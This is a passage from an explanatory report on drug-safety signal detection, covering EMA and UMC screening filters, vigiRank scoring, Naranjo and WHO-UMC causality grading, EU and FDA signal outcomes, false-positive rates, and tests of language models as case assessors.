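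Another filter shows reviewers a pair only when it passes the threshold for the first time. From 2009 to 2013, UMC screened VigiBase every quarter in this way. One of its filters selected pairs whose IC lower limit had just risen above zero for the first time and that also met these conditions:

- The drug had first appeared in VigiBase no more than five years earlier.
- The event was on a list of "critical terms" in the WHO's own dictionary of reactions.
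- There were at most 30 reports, from at least two countries.

The upper limit of 30 reports fits UMC's aim of finding side effects that nobody had noticed yet. More reports usually mean stronger evidence, but someone has probably already noticed a pair with hundreds of them.

First-time filters save a great deal of work, but reviewers see each pair only once, usually when it has few reports. If they dismiss a pair when it has four poor reports, the filter will not bring it back when four good ones arrive. UMC's reviewers can avoid this by keeping a pair under review, which postpones the decision until more reports come in.

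Panajotovikj and Mestres report that the number of first-time flags in FAERS has been falling since about 2020. They suggest that the database is becoming saturated, meaning that most of the pairs that can be flagged already have been. A filter that keeps only first-time flags would then produce less work each year, even as the total number of flags grows.

### How often to look

Agencies also save effort by checking some medicines less often. In 2025 EMA's system produced 14,555 monitoring reports covering 2,799 substances. Each report is a table of the pairs for one substance. Of these reports, 7,731 were monthly, 5,169 quarterly and 1,655 half-yearly. If each substance stayed on the same schedule all year, about 640 substances were checked monthly, 1,290 quarterly and 830 half-yearly.

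The validation studies behind EMA's guidance used a one-month interval between checks, and the guidance allows more frequent checks during vaccination campaigns. EMA also suggests watching for sudden jumps in the number of reports, because a contaminated batch or a new pattern of abuse can produce a burst that barely changes a statistic based on 20 years of data. But publicity and seasonal use can cause similar bursts, and EMA says researchers have done little to test how well methods for detecting them work.

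More people screening the same data does not necessarily help. From 2018 to 2025, the EU ran a pilot in which companies screened EudraVigilance for selected substances. They sent in 61 separate notifications of signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid, and one went on to the safety committee. The EU ended the pilot in 2025 and dropped the requirement for such notifications.

### Lists of serious events

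EMA uses two lists of serious events, which have opposite effects on the worklist. The Important Medical Events list removes pairs, because under the EU's rule a pair can become a flag only if its event is on the list. The filter is loose because the list is long. The regulatory-affairs society RAPS put it at nearly 8,000 terms, updated twice a year.

The list of designated medical events adds drug-event pairs to the worklist. EMA's *Signal management* calls the list a "safety net", and reviewers look at reports of these events whatever the statistics show. RAPS counted 62 items on it, including anaphylactic shock, liver failure, blindness and pancreatitis, which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, since a report of one is weak evidence that a particular drug caused it.

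This reasoning is Bayesian, although no one calculates the probabilities. If medicines cause most cases of an event, a single report gives fair grounds for suspecting the drug, and waiting for five would waste time. Candore's figures support this. Among pairs with a designated event that had not passed the statistical threshold, about 14% were known side effects, nearly the same as the 15.3% among pairs that had passed it with at least five reports.

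Deaths are a much poorer guide. Among pairs with a fatal important event and no flag, just over 2% were known side effects. Seriously ill people take many medicines and often die of their illness, so a death alone is weak evidence that a drug caused harm. EMA highlights these pairs anyway because the stakes are high if one is real, but it acknowledges in its guidance that the criterion is imprecise and may produce many false positives.

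EMA recommends a lower minimum number of reports for children, because fewer reports concern them, and keeps an additional list of events that tend to be more serious in children than in adults. Its system also divides the ROR among children by the ROR among everyone else. A high ratio points to drug-event pairs with a stronger signal in children than in other patients, so reviewers don't have to go through all the adult flags again. The same calculation also applies to older patients.

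In EMA's combined system, a pair reaches reviewers if it meets any one of the statistical or clinical conditions. Reviewers also see whether the reports include medication errors, published case reports, or patients whose symptoms came back when they took the drug again. Candore compared this system with the one it replaced. Highlighted pairs fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while validated signals rose from three to seven. The reduction in volume is clear, but three and seven signals are too few to show that detection improved. The new system still highlighted more than 10,000 pairs for each validated signal, so reviewers had to dismiss nearly all of them quickly.

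Experts wrote these lists by hand. OHDSI's *A Universal Prioritized Set of Pharmacovigilance Outcomes Derived From Nine Complementary Sources* (2026) presents a list that two researchers compiled with large language models.

### From filters to scores

Filters leave the remaining pairs unranked, and one way to rank them is to award points. *Post-marketing safety profile of lumacaftor/ivacaftor in cystic fibrosis treatment*, a 2026 FAERS analysis, gives each flag up to two points on each of four criteria: how often the drug's reports mention the event, how high the ROR's lower limit is, what share of the reports are fatal, and whether the event is on one of EMA's two lists. Flags with six or more points are classed as high priority.

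Such a score is easy to understand, but its weights are a matter of opinion. A fatality rate above 50% gets as many points as a place on the designated list, although Candore's figures suggest that the list predicts far better which pairs are real. When the disease being treated shortens lives, a high fatality rate may also reflect the disease.

The points score combines questions that *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) lists separately: whether the suspicion is new, how strong the evidence is, and how much the effect could harm public health. UMC keeps them separate by using filters to select new drugs and serious events, then ranking the results by strength of evidence alone.

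### How vigiRank scores a pair

UMC's ranking method, vigiRank, starts from the observation that disproportionality treats all reports as equal. A detailed account from a hospital doctor and a form with two boxes filled in each add one to the count. vigiRank uses five predictors, four of which depend on what the reports contain or where and when they came from:

- **Disproportionality:** whether the IC's lower limit is above zero in the whole database, or the pair stands out within a subgroup such as an age group.
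- **Informative reports:** how many reports score at least 0.9 out of 1 for completeness.
- **Recent reports:** how many arrived in the past three years.
- **Narratives:** how many include a written account of the case.
- **Geographic spread:** how many countries have a positive IC for the pair.

The completeness score, vigiGrade, is based on whether a report gives details such as the patient's age, the dose and the time before symptoms began. According to UMC's *vigiMethods*, the score's main purpose is to show countries where their data are poor, but it also proved to be an indicator of true signals.

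The method first transforms the counts so that each additional report adds less than the one before. Otherwise the pairs with the most reports would always come out on top. It then multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

log-odds = −3.45 + weighted predictors

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) includes a worked example of a fictional drug-event pair with eight reports. Three are informative, three are recent and three have narratives. The pair is disproportionate, and four countries have a positive IC. Together the predictors add 2.0 to the log-odds, bringing them to −1.45, which gives a score of 0.19.

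Scores can range from 0.011 to 0.34, and a pair with disproportionality and nothing else in its favour scores 0.023. These figures imply that disproportionality adds about 0.75 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds. Informative reports, narratives and geographic spread can together add about 2.0, which multiplies the odds by seven or eight. Having recent reports adds nothing, but a pair with none loses about 1.05. A pair can therefore rank high without being disproportionate.

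UMC's researchers estimated the weights from past signals. They took 264 pairs that EMA had investigated as possible signals between 2003 and 2007, and 20 times as many randomly chosen pairs that were unlikely to be side effects. They reconstructed VigiBase as it would have looked at the end of 2004, when most of the 264 were still under suspicion or had not yet come to EMA's attention. The date matters because doctors report a side effect differently once a warning has appeared, so a model trained on well-known side effects might learn to recognise only those that are already well known.

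The researchers fitted the model by lasso regression, which sets the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. One discarded predictor was the return of symptoms when a patient takes the drug again, which experts regard as strong evidence. This may be because the database's coded entries for it are unreliable. The remaining predictors include two that measure only how much information the reports contain. These may be useful because people write more detailed reports when they have good reason to suspect the drug.

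On the same set of pairs, vigiRank ranked a real signal above an unlikely pair 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the IC's lower limit and 70.7% for a simple count of reports.

### Testing vigiRank on new signals

Caster and colleagues then tested vigiRank on signals that nobody had found yet. In May 2014, UMC's staff scored pairs that met the earlier filter's conditions on new drugs, critical terms, number of reports and number of countries. They worked down the list from the highest score and sent promising pairs to experts for in-depth assessment. A pair counted as a signal if UMC decided to notify the countries in the WHO's programme. The comparison group was pairs that staff had assessed between 2009 and 2013, when they relied on pairs crossing the IC threshold for the first time.

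| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 18 (9.3%) | 215 (14%) |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

With vigiRank, staff needed fewer than half as many initial assessments to find a signal. A third of the pairs that experts received became signals, compared with about 9% before.

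However, the 3.1% is based on only six signals, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 1% to 7%. The difference from disproportionality is barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant with five signals instead of six.

This was also a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides vigiRank. In 2014 UMC moved from a small group of assessors who worked over long periods to a larger, more varied group working in bursts of about two weeks. Some of the doctors who approved pairs for in-depth assessment had changed too. Caster and colleagues argue that this would mainly affect which pairs went forward and hardly affect the experts' final verdicts. But only pairs that go forward can become signals, so if the new assessors were better at recognising promising pairs, they contributed to the improvement.

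Staff also used the two methods differently. With vigiRank they reviewed only the top of a ranked list, whereas with the IC they reviewed every pair that had newly crossed a threshold. Ranking pairs by the IC and stopping after the first 194 might also have produced more signals per assessment. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain, which was larger than the earlier test on past signals had suggested. No one assessed a sample of low-scoring pairs, so the study cannot show how many signals were at the bottom of vigiRank's list.

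The results also show why reviewers should use the score only to rank pairs. All 194 pairs scored at least 0.061, so if the scores were true probabilities, at least 12 pairs should have become signals, twice as many as did. The model was trained on a set in which one pair in 21 was a real signal, and real signals may be much rarer among the pairs staff review.

Caster and colleagues described their result as a first success that needed independent verification. UMC still uses vigiRank, but no other agency seems to have published a comparable test. The weights reflect VigiBase and its mix of countries, so another agency would ideally refit them to its own past signals. It would also need its own measure of completeness. *Vigi4Eudra-score* (2026) offers such a measure for EudraVigilance, modelled on vigiGrade.

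## What experts do with a flagged pair

A flag means only that a drug and an event are reported together unusually often. To judge whether the drug could be responsible, a reviewer has to read the individual reports and ask what a doctor would ask about each patient.

Co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that combines sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim, went through this kind of review in 2025 because it was suspected of causing circulatory shock, a dangerous failure of blood flow. In May the EU's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), recommended a new warning after considering the literature, the reports in EudraVigilance and a company's review of the cases so far (EMA, *PRAC recommendations on signals*, 2025). EMA's summary doesn't include case counts or show whether a flag or a journal article first drew attention to the pair.

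### Reading the cases

A reviewer first needs to know how many patients the reports describe. In 2025 EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicate reports and created 106,666 merged master reports, about twice as many as in 2024. It attributes the increase partly to a more precise matching algorithm and partly to clearing small clusters of duplicates from Canada. Missed duplicates matter most when a flagged pair has few reports.

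The reviewer then reads the written accounts to check whether the patients had the event and, if so, what kind. Shock can follow heavy bleeding, a heart attack, a severe infection or an allergic reaction, and the coded term may not distinguish between them. Doctors already knew that co-trimoxazole can cause allergic reactions, but the new product information describes shock that often comes with fever and does not respond to the standard treatment for allergy, a difference that a count of reports could not have revealed.

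Timing can rule a drug out, since shock that began the day before the first tablet cannot be a side effect. If the harm began after the first dose, experts check whether the delay is plausible for that kind of harm. An immune reaction may take days on first exposure and only hours on the second. A tumour found a week after the first dose must have started growing before the patient took the drug.

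Reviewers also look at what happened when the patient stopped the drug, which they call dechallenge. Recovery is fairly weak evidence, because many illnesses pass on their own and a hospital will also be treating the shock in other ways. If symptoms return when the patient restarts the drug, which is called rechallenge, the evidence is much stronger. Suppose an unrelated episode of shock had a 1 in 100 chance of happening on the first day of a course of tablets. The chance of that in two courses in a row would be 1 in 10,000 if the episodes were independent. With an antibiotic they may not be independent, since the patient probably started the second course because of another infection, and infection can cause shock by itself. Doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a life-threatening reaction, so this evidence is rare.

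Infection is the main alternative explanation for the co-trimoxazole cases. *Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole induced circulatory shock in a human immunodeficiency virus uninfected patient*, a 2018 case report and review, describes reactions that resemble septic shock, which is caused by infection. Nearly all the published cases had occurred in people with HIV, who are also more prone to serious infections. A reviewer would therefore check whether blood tests found bacteria, what other medicines the patient took, and whether the patient recovered without further antibiotics. A negative blood test makes infection less likely but does not rule it out.

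Another signal from the same committee meeting shows how biology can help experts assess a flagged pair. It linked the antidepressant sertraline with a muscle disorder resembling multiple acyl-coenzyme A dehydrogenase deficiency (MADD). MADD is an inherited disease in which the body cannot process fats and proteins normally, and Ingoglia, Tanfous and colleagues (2024), in *MADD-like pattern of acylcarnitines associated with sertraline use*, attribute it to variants in any of three genes. *Sertraline*, a notice from Egypt's drug regulator (EDA), describes an acquired disorder that resembles late-onset MADD in symptoms and biochemistry. Sertraline could plausibly cause such a disorder by interfering with the same chemical pathway that MADD disrupts. But a patient might instead have the inherited disease and happen to notice it while taking sertraline, which is a very common antidepressant,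 so a genetic test would help distinguish the two.

The absence of a known mechanism counts for less. Nobody knew how thalidomide damaged embryos when countries withdrew it.

Finally, reviewers search the literature for similar cases, controlled studies and laboratory work. The search can show that a suspicion is old. For example, the review of co-trimoxazole reactions appeared seven years before the EU's warning.

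### Two ways to grade a case

Assessors often summarise their judgement of a case on a standard scale. The WHO-UMC system has four categories for cases with enough information to judge:

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible recovery, and return on restarting if needed to settle the matter |
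| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable recovery; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide a plausible explanation | No requirement |

"Certain" also requires a specific, well-defined event. If infection could explain a patient's shock, the case is at most "possible", even if the dates are exact. Two further categories cover cases that need more data before assessors can judge them and cases where the information is too poor or contradictory for them ever to do so.

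The Naranjo scale, published by Naranjo and colleagues in 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. Each answer has a score, and the score for "unknown" is always zero. The table shows the scores for two invented reports of shock with co-trimoxazole. In the detailed report, the patient recovered after stopping the drug and collapsed again on restarting it, and tests ruled out other causes. The bare report has no dates or follow-up and mentions an infection.

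| Question | Yes | No | Detailed report | Bare report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did the event return on restarting? | +2 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
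| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Was the drug in the blood at a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **0** |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The detailed report is therefore "probable" and the bare one "doubtful", although both could describe the same patient. The first question also gives new side effects a lower score. Once other people have established the reaction, the detailed case gains a point and becomes "definite", without any new facts about the patient.

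Most reports in the public US data look more like the bare one. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had four people apply the scale to 723 FAERS reports. The assessors scored timing as zero in 99% of the reports because the treatment dates were missing, and they gave zero on questions 7 to 9 every time. They rarely had information about stopping or restarting the drug. A case with zeros for questions 2 to 4 and 6 to 9 can reach at most 4 points, which is only "possible".

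*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports a similar pattern for 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 FAERS reports. Human assessors classed 867 pairs as doubtful, 685 as possible, 10 as probable and none as definite. Both teams worked from summaries of the coded fields in the public files. Agency staff can also read the written accounts, so they should be able to answer more of the questions.

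### How far assessors agree

Simple percentages exaggerate how well assessors agree. If two people each label 90% of cases "possible" and the rest "doubtful", entirely at random, they will still agree on 82%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts independently assessed 31 drug-event pairs. Overall kappa was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.12 for the search for causes other than the drug, the question that matters most for co-trimoxazole.

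Thirty-one pairs is a small sample, but the result gives reason not to treat any one expert's verdict as the truth. With a scale, assessors answer the same questions and can see where they differ, but they may still lack a date they need, and they still have to decide how seriously to take a possible infection.

Reviewers can partly make up for this by considering the cases together. Ten "possible" cases may be persuasive if all ten patients had the same unusual symptoms after a similar interval, even though no single case would be. For example, fever with shock that does not respond to allergy treatment could be persuasive if it recurred across cases. Reviewers therefore judge a signal on the whole set of cases and the other evidence, with no agreed formula for turning the individual scores into a decision.

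### From validation to a new warning in the EU

The EU divides the work according to how a medicine was approved. EMA monitors centrally authorised medicines, which have a single approval for the whole EU. National agencies monitor the rest, and a lead member state is responsible for each of 1,695 substances. Co-trimoxazole and sertraline are in the national group.

1. **Validation.** EMA or the national agency checks whether the evidence points to a new risk, or a new aspect of a known one, strongly enough to justify further analysis.
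2. **Confirmation.** An expert from the responsible member state decides whether the signal should go to the safety committee.
3. **Assessment.** The committee decides how urgent the signal is, weighs the evidence and often asks the company for more.
4. **Action.** The committee makes a recommendation, and companies and regulators carry it out.

The third step can take months. At its May 2025 meeting the committee requested more information on six signals, with deadlines between late June and late August. By the end of the year, three of the six had led to changes in the product information, two had ended in routine monitoring, and one was still open.

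For co-trimoxazole, companies, including makers of generic versions, had two months from publication to apply for the new wording. The product information now gives the frequency of shock as "not known", because spontaneous reports cannot show how many people took the drug without harm. The leaflet tells patients to call the emergency department if they develop several symptoms such as fever, very low blood pressure and a faster heartbeat. Other countries also use the committee's findings. DRAP's *Safety Alert of Risk of Circulatory Shock with the Sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim* (2026), from Pakistan's drug regulator, cites the EU recommendation, which the committee had adopted nine months earlier.

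### What happened to the EU's signals in 2025

In 2025, EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals involving 995 active substances. All the signals concerned centrally authorised medicines. About 68% of the signals came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

| Result of EMA's review | Potential signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without validation | 894 | 74.4% |
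| Kept under monitoring | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review still under way | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the safety committee | 33 | 2.7% |

About one in 36 potential signals reached the committee, close to the 3.1% of initial assessments that became signals in UMC's test of vigiRank. Closing a review means the evidence did not justify going further; it does not show that the drug is harmless.

The number of reviews has fallen every year since 2020, when EMA's staff carried out 1,888. EMA describes the share of reviewed pairs that staff validated as fairly stable at about 3%. That share should have risen if staff had simply stopped reviewing the least promising pairs.

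National agencies supplied another 27 signals, bringing the committee's total to 60, so dividing 60 by 1,201 would overstate the share of EMA's own reviews that succeed. The committee had assessed 71 signals in each of the two previous years, according to EMA's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2025).

Of the 60 signals, 39 had an outcome by the end of the year and 21 were still open. Two-thirds of those with an outcome (26) led to changes in the product information, and 12 led to continued routine monitoring. The remaining one, on elderly patients who needed hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a full EU review of the product. Several groups of people had already rejected most of the weak signals before this stage.

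Some open signals will take years to settle. One concerns whether children are more likely to have developmental disorders if their fathers took the epilepsy drug valproate before conception. Yasmeen reports in *PRAC Finds Inconsistent Evidence on Paternal Valproate Risk in Children* that the committee found the evidence inconsistent in June 2026. Precautions for male patients remain in place while researchers complete a multinational study, which they expect to finish in 2028.

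Companies and regulators can also judge the same evidence differently. In the EU's pilot of company screening, which ended in 2025, companies validated 61 signals before submitting them. Regulators accepted only 13 and confirmed one, which the committee assessed in 2023. EMA does not give reasons for the rejections, but some of the rejected signals may have concerned risks that regulators were already examining.

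### How the FDA's process compares

*Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* explains that in the United States, reviewers at the FDA's centres for drugs and for biological products evaluate FAERS reports. If they find a possible problem, they may look for more evidence in other databases, including the FDA's Sentinel System, which draws on insurance claims and health records. The agency can then change the product's label, restrict its use, warn the public or, in rare cases, remove it from the market.

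A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish potential signals from FAERS every quarter, YubaNet reports, which has allowed outsiders to check what became of them. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), a study in the *BMJ*, followed the 603 signals the FDA published between 2008 and 2019, a median of 48 a year. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them. Of these, 322 (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change, and the other 91 had led to no action.

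The 78% is much closer to the two-thirds of completed EU committee assessments that changed product information than to the 2.7% of EMA's reviews that reached the committee. The published FDA list, like the committee's agenda, contains suspicions that staff have already selected, so neither the 78% nor the two-thirds is much evidence of the quality of the initial flags.

The *BMJ* study also tested whether other evidence supported the FDA's decisions. For signals published in 2014 and 2015, it searched for research from before and after the FDA published them, and found relevant work on 57 signals that the agency had resolved. At least one published study corroborated the FDA's action for only 17 of these (30%). Sentinel assessments were available for four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

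A warning can be right without corroboration. About 70% of the 1,712 publications in the search were case reports or series, which cannot measure how much a drug raises a risk, and a very rare side effect may never be properly studied. The study suggests that the FDA may have acted on unpublished evidence, or that it should evaluate signals more thoroughly. Either way, label changes are not reliable enough to serve as the list of real side effects that researchers score their methods against.

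### Language models as case assessors

Reading and grading cases takes a lot of expert time, and researchers have begun testing whether language models can help. Heckmann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same 723 case summaries that their human assessors had graded. The model answered one Naranjo question at a time, giving a score and a reason for each. The human assessors were three master's students and a doctor who assesses cases for a drug company, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

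The model did well on questions where the answer was almost always "unknown". On the harder ones, it matched the human score in 64% of cases for timing, 74% for other causes and 65% for objective evidence. Kappa for the last two was only about 0.2. The correlation between the model's total scores and the humans' was only 0.08.

GPT-5.2's most common mistake on timing was to assume that the event followed the drug when the report gave no dates. This adds two points, which is enough to move a case from "possible" to "probable". On objective evidence it scored too low, giving zero in 247 cases where the humans gave a point. These errors help explain why GPT-5.2 agreed with the humans on the final category 45% of the time, compared with 63% for an earlier biomedical model in a separate test of 150 reports, even though GPT-5.2 did better on the individual questions.

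Heckmann and colleagues then tried to improve the result by adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Agreement on the final category for a sample of 100 cases rose from 45% to 72%. But they searched for good settings using the humans' answers to those cases, which nobody would have for a new report, and temperature made no systematic difference overall. The results also imply that the humans had labelled 65 of the 100 cases "possible" and the other 35 "doubtful", so labelling every case "possible" without reading it would have produced 65% agreement.

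Lopez and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. One agent searched for published articles, another checked the drug's label, a third decided whether a doctor could observe or measure the event, and the fourth assessed the case as a whole. A junior human assessor then read the agents' explanations and assigned the Naranjo scores.

The final category matched the reference in 79.4% of the 1,562 pairs, with a kappa of 0.59. Labelling every pair "doubtful" would have matched only 56%. But the test measured a person working with AI. A junior assessor, apparently the same person, drafted the reference scores, and a senior expert then reviewed them. A single report supplied 371 of the pairs, almost a quarter, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

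Other causes were again the hardest question. The two sets of scores matched for 85.4% of pairs, but about 80% would have matched by chance, and kappa was 0.27. The AI-assisted score was lower than the reference for 205 pairs and higher for 23, which suggests that the agents accepted other explanations more readily than the human experts did. Lopez and colleagues point out that this does not show who was right. The difference would still matter if an agency used such a system to decide which cases people read. Of the 685 pairs that the experts rated "possible", 195 were "doubtful" by the AI-assisted scores, so a reviewer who skipped the doubtful pairs would have missed 28% of the possible ones.

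Supplying examples of earlier expert decisions seemed to help. In a subset of 60 pairs, agreement with the experts rose from 18% to 100% on objective evidence and from 65% to 83% on other causes. However, Lopez and colleagues had chosen these pairs because the first set of answers differed from the experts' on at least one question, which left plenty of room for improvement. They also could not trace the improved scores back to the original computer logs.

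Models may also react to details that should make no difference. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) took 1,000 FAERS records of cancer patients and asked two models whether the recorded event would happen. They added facts to the prompt, such as the person's housing or education. In the role of a general practitioner, GPT-4o answered correctly for 76% of records when the prompt mentioned homelessness and 52% when it mentioned owning a home. The event had happened in every record, so a higher score means only that the model said "yes" more often.

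The test probably exaggerates the problem. The prompt stated that the answer was "yes" without the added fact, then instructed the model to reconsider in light of that fact, which probably encouraged it to change its answer. Both models are also old, and predicting an event is different from judging its cause. But written accounts of real cases contain many personal details, so an agency could usefully run the same kind of check by changing one irrelevant fact and seeing whether the assessment changes.

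Newer models may well reason better about other causes, but the same dates and test results will still be missing. Heckmann and colleagues suggest having a model do a first pass, handling clear cases and referring ambiguous ones to people. Lopez and colleagues see their system as support for experts. Neither team tested whether reviewers using a model make better or faster decisions about signals.

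EMA and the national agencies are running pilots of their own on automatic literature review, a reference set of known side effects, and "automatic case adjudication". EMA's annual report for 2025 gives no results from these pilots. The working group responsible has proposed that agencies validate each tool before adopting it.

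## How many flags are false and why

In 2025 EMA's staff closed about three-quarters of their reviews without validating a signal. That figure isn't the share of flags that are false, because nearly a third of the reviews began with a journal article or another source instead of a flag. Staff also close a review when the product information already covers the effect or when the reports are too thin to support a conclusion, and in either case the drug may still have caused the effect.

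Two other figures describe the statistics better. The false-positive rate is the share of drug-event pairs with no causal link that a method flags anyway. The share of flags that are false is 100% minus the precision, and it is usually far higher.

### How rare side effects lower precision

Suppose a database contains 100,000 drug-event pairs, and the drug causes the event in 1% of them. A method has a sensitivity of 50%, so it flags half of the real side effects. Its specificity is 95%, so it doesn't flag 95% of the unrelated pairs.

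| | Real side effects | Unrelated pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 4,950 | 5,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 94,050 | 94,550 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The false-positive rate is 5%, yet 91% of the flags are false, because there are 99 unrelated pairs for every real side effect. Precision is 500/5,450, or about 9%. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

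where *p* is the share of pairs that are real, known as the base rate.

By this formula, precision improves more from cutting false positives, or from screening pairs that are more likely to be real, than from catching more of the real side effects. A method that caught every real side effect would still have a precision of 17% if its false-positive rate stayed at 5%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 34%, even if the method still missed half of the real side effects. Screening a group of pairs in which 5% are real, instead of 1%, would have almost the same effect. EMA's list of designated medical events raises the share of real pairs by picking out events that medicines often cause.

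### What tests have measured

Simulations are the cleanest test because the researchers decide which links are real. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* includes simulations in which the PRR and ROR flagged 2.0% to 3.3% of unrelated drug-event pairs. The two statistics flagged 24% to 35% of pairs when the drug raised the event's probability to 1.5 times its usual level, and 80% to 96% when the drug raised it to 2.5 times.

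Tests on real reports need a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs that researchers treat as true or false side effects. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested 165 true and 234 false pairs in VigiBase. The pairs cover 181 drugs and four events: heart attack, liver injury, kidney injury and bleeding in the gut. A standard ROR rule flagged 17 of the false pairs (7.3%) and missed 59 of the true ones (35.7%).

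The false-positive rate was more than twice as high as in the simulations. Simulated reports vary only at random, so the gap suggests that biases in real reports produce more false flags than chance does. The comparison is rough because the tests used different data and some of the 234 "false" pairs may be real side effects.

About 86% of the flags in the VigiBase test were true, partly because real side effects made up 41% of the reference set. If only 1% of drug-event pairs were real side effects and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of flags would be true.

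Other tests have produced very different figures for precision, depending on what the researchers screened:

| Test | Pairs screened | Share of flags matching known side effects |
|---|---|---|
| First UK trial of the PRR | Events reported with 15 new drugs that had many reports | 70% |
| Candore and colleagues | Important events reported with centrally authorised medicines | 13.6% |
| Khouri and colleagues | 399 selected pairs, 41% of them real | About 86% |

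The UK figure comes from staff who inspected each flag, so they could accept "jaundice" as a match if the product information said "hepatitis". Candore and colleagues compared coded terms and counted any unlisted pair as false. They point out that this slightly understates precision, because some unlisted pairs may be unconfirmed side effects. Their figure is still the best of the three as a guide to an agency's routine work, because they tested EMA's actual rule on the medicines the agency monitors.

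PROTECT, the European research project, ran a broader comparison. Its researchers compiled the known side effects of 220 products and tested 15 algorithms on seven databases: four from companies, one national and two international. The algorithms used five disproportionality statistics with various thresholds. No algorithm was best everywhere, and the threshold mattered far more than the statistic. An algorithm that beat another in one database usually did so in the others, but its sensitivity and precision varied between databases. An agency therefore has to measure both on its own reports.

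Precision fell over a product's life with every method. Hammad and colleagues attribute the decline partly to reports becoming more numerous and varied as more kinds of patients take the drug and doctors prescribe it for unapproved uses. Another likely reason is that the strongest real side effects pass the threshold early, so a larger share of later flags comes from chance and bias.

An earlier test on FAERS used the same 399 pairs as the VigiBase study. Methods that tried to correct for confounding and masking did better than those that did not, and some events were easier to detect than others. Khouri and colleagues report that overall performance in the FAERS test was worse than in theirs. They suggest this was because the FAERS test had 5 million reports, compared with 21 million in VigiBase, and defined the events more narrowly.

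### Does a narrower comparison help?

Some reports about prostate cancer drugs include symptoms of the cancer itself. When these reports are compared with those for all other drugs in a database, a drug can seem to cause the disease it treats. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tested whether comparing drugs only with others from the same therapeutic area avoids this problem. The researchers chose two prostate cancer drugs, bicalutamide and abiraterone, and two diabetes drugs, metformin and vildagliptin. Clinical experts sorted the flags into known side effects, false flags caused by the disease, and flags that needed further review.

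The narrower comparison removed up to 63% of the flags caused by the disease. It found at least as many known side effects as the ordinary PRR for three of the drugs, but missed one of metformin's 12. When the researchers narrowed the comparison further, to other drugs of metformin's class, they detected none of metformin's known side effects.

Khouri and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar method. Comparing drugs within therapeutic areas raised the share of false pairs flagged from 7.3% to 16.6% and the share of true pairs missed from 35.7% to 52.1%. They defined every area by the same level of a standard drug classification, which sometimes groups drugs that share side effects, so none of them stands out. The prostate and diabetes researchers chose comparison groups to suit particular diseases, and mainly wanted to remove flags caused by those diseases. Their method looks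 useful for that purpose, but a test of four drugs does not justify applying it to a whole database.

### How reference sets bias the scores

Researchers can find true side effects in product information, but no document lists the events that a drug definitely doesn't cause. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* points out that nobody can firmly establish true negatives, because new side effects must come from the drug-event pairs that look negative today. Its researchers therefore chose not to calculate a formal precision and instead used the ratio of disease-related flags to flags worth reviewing.

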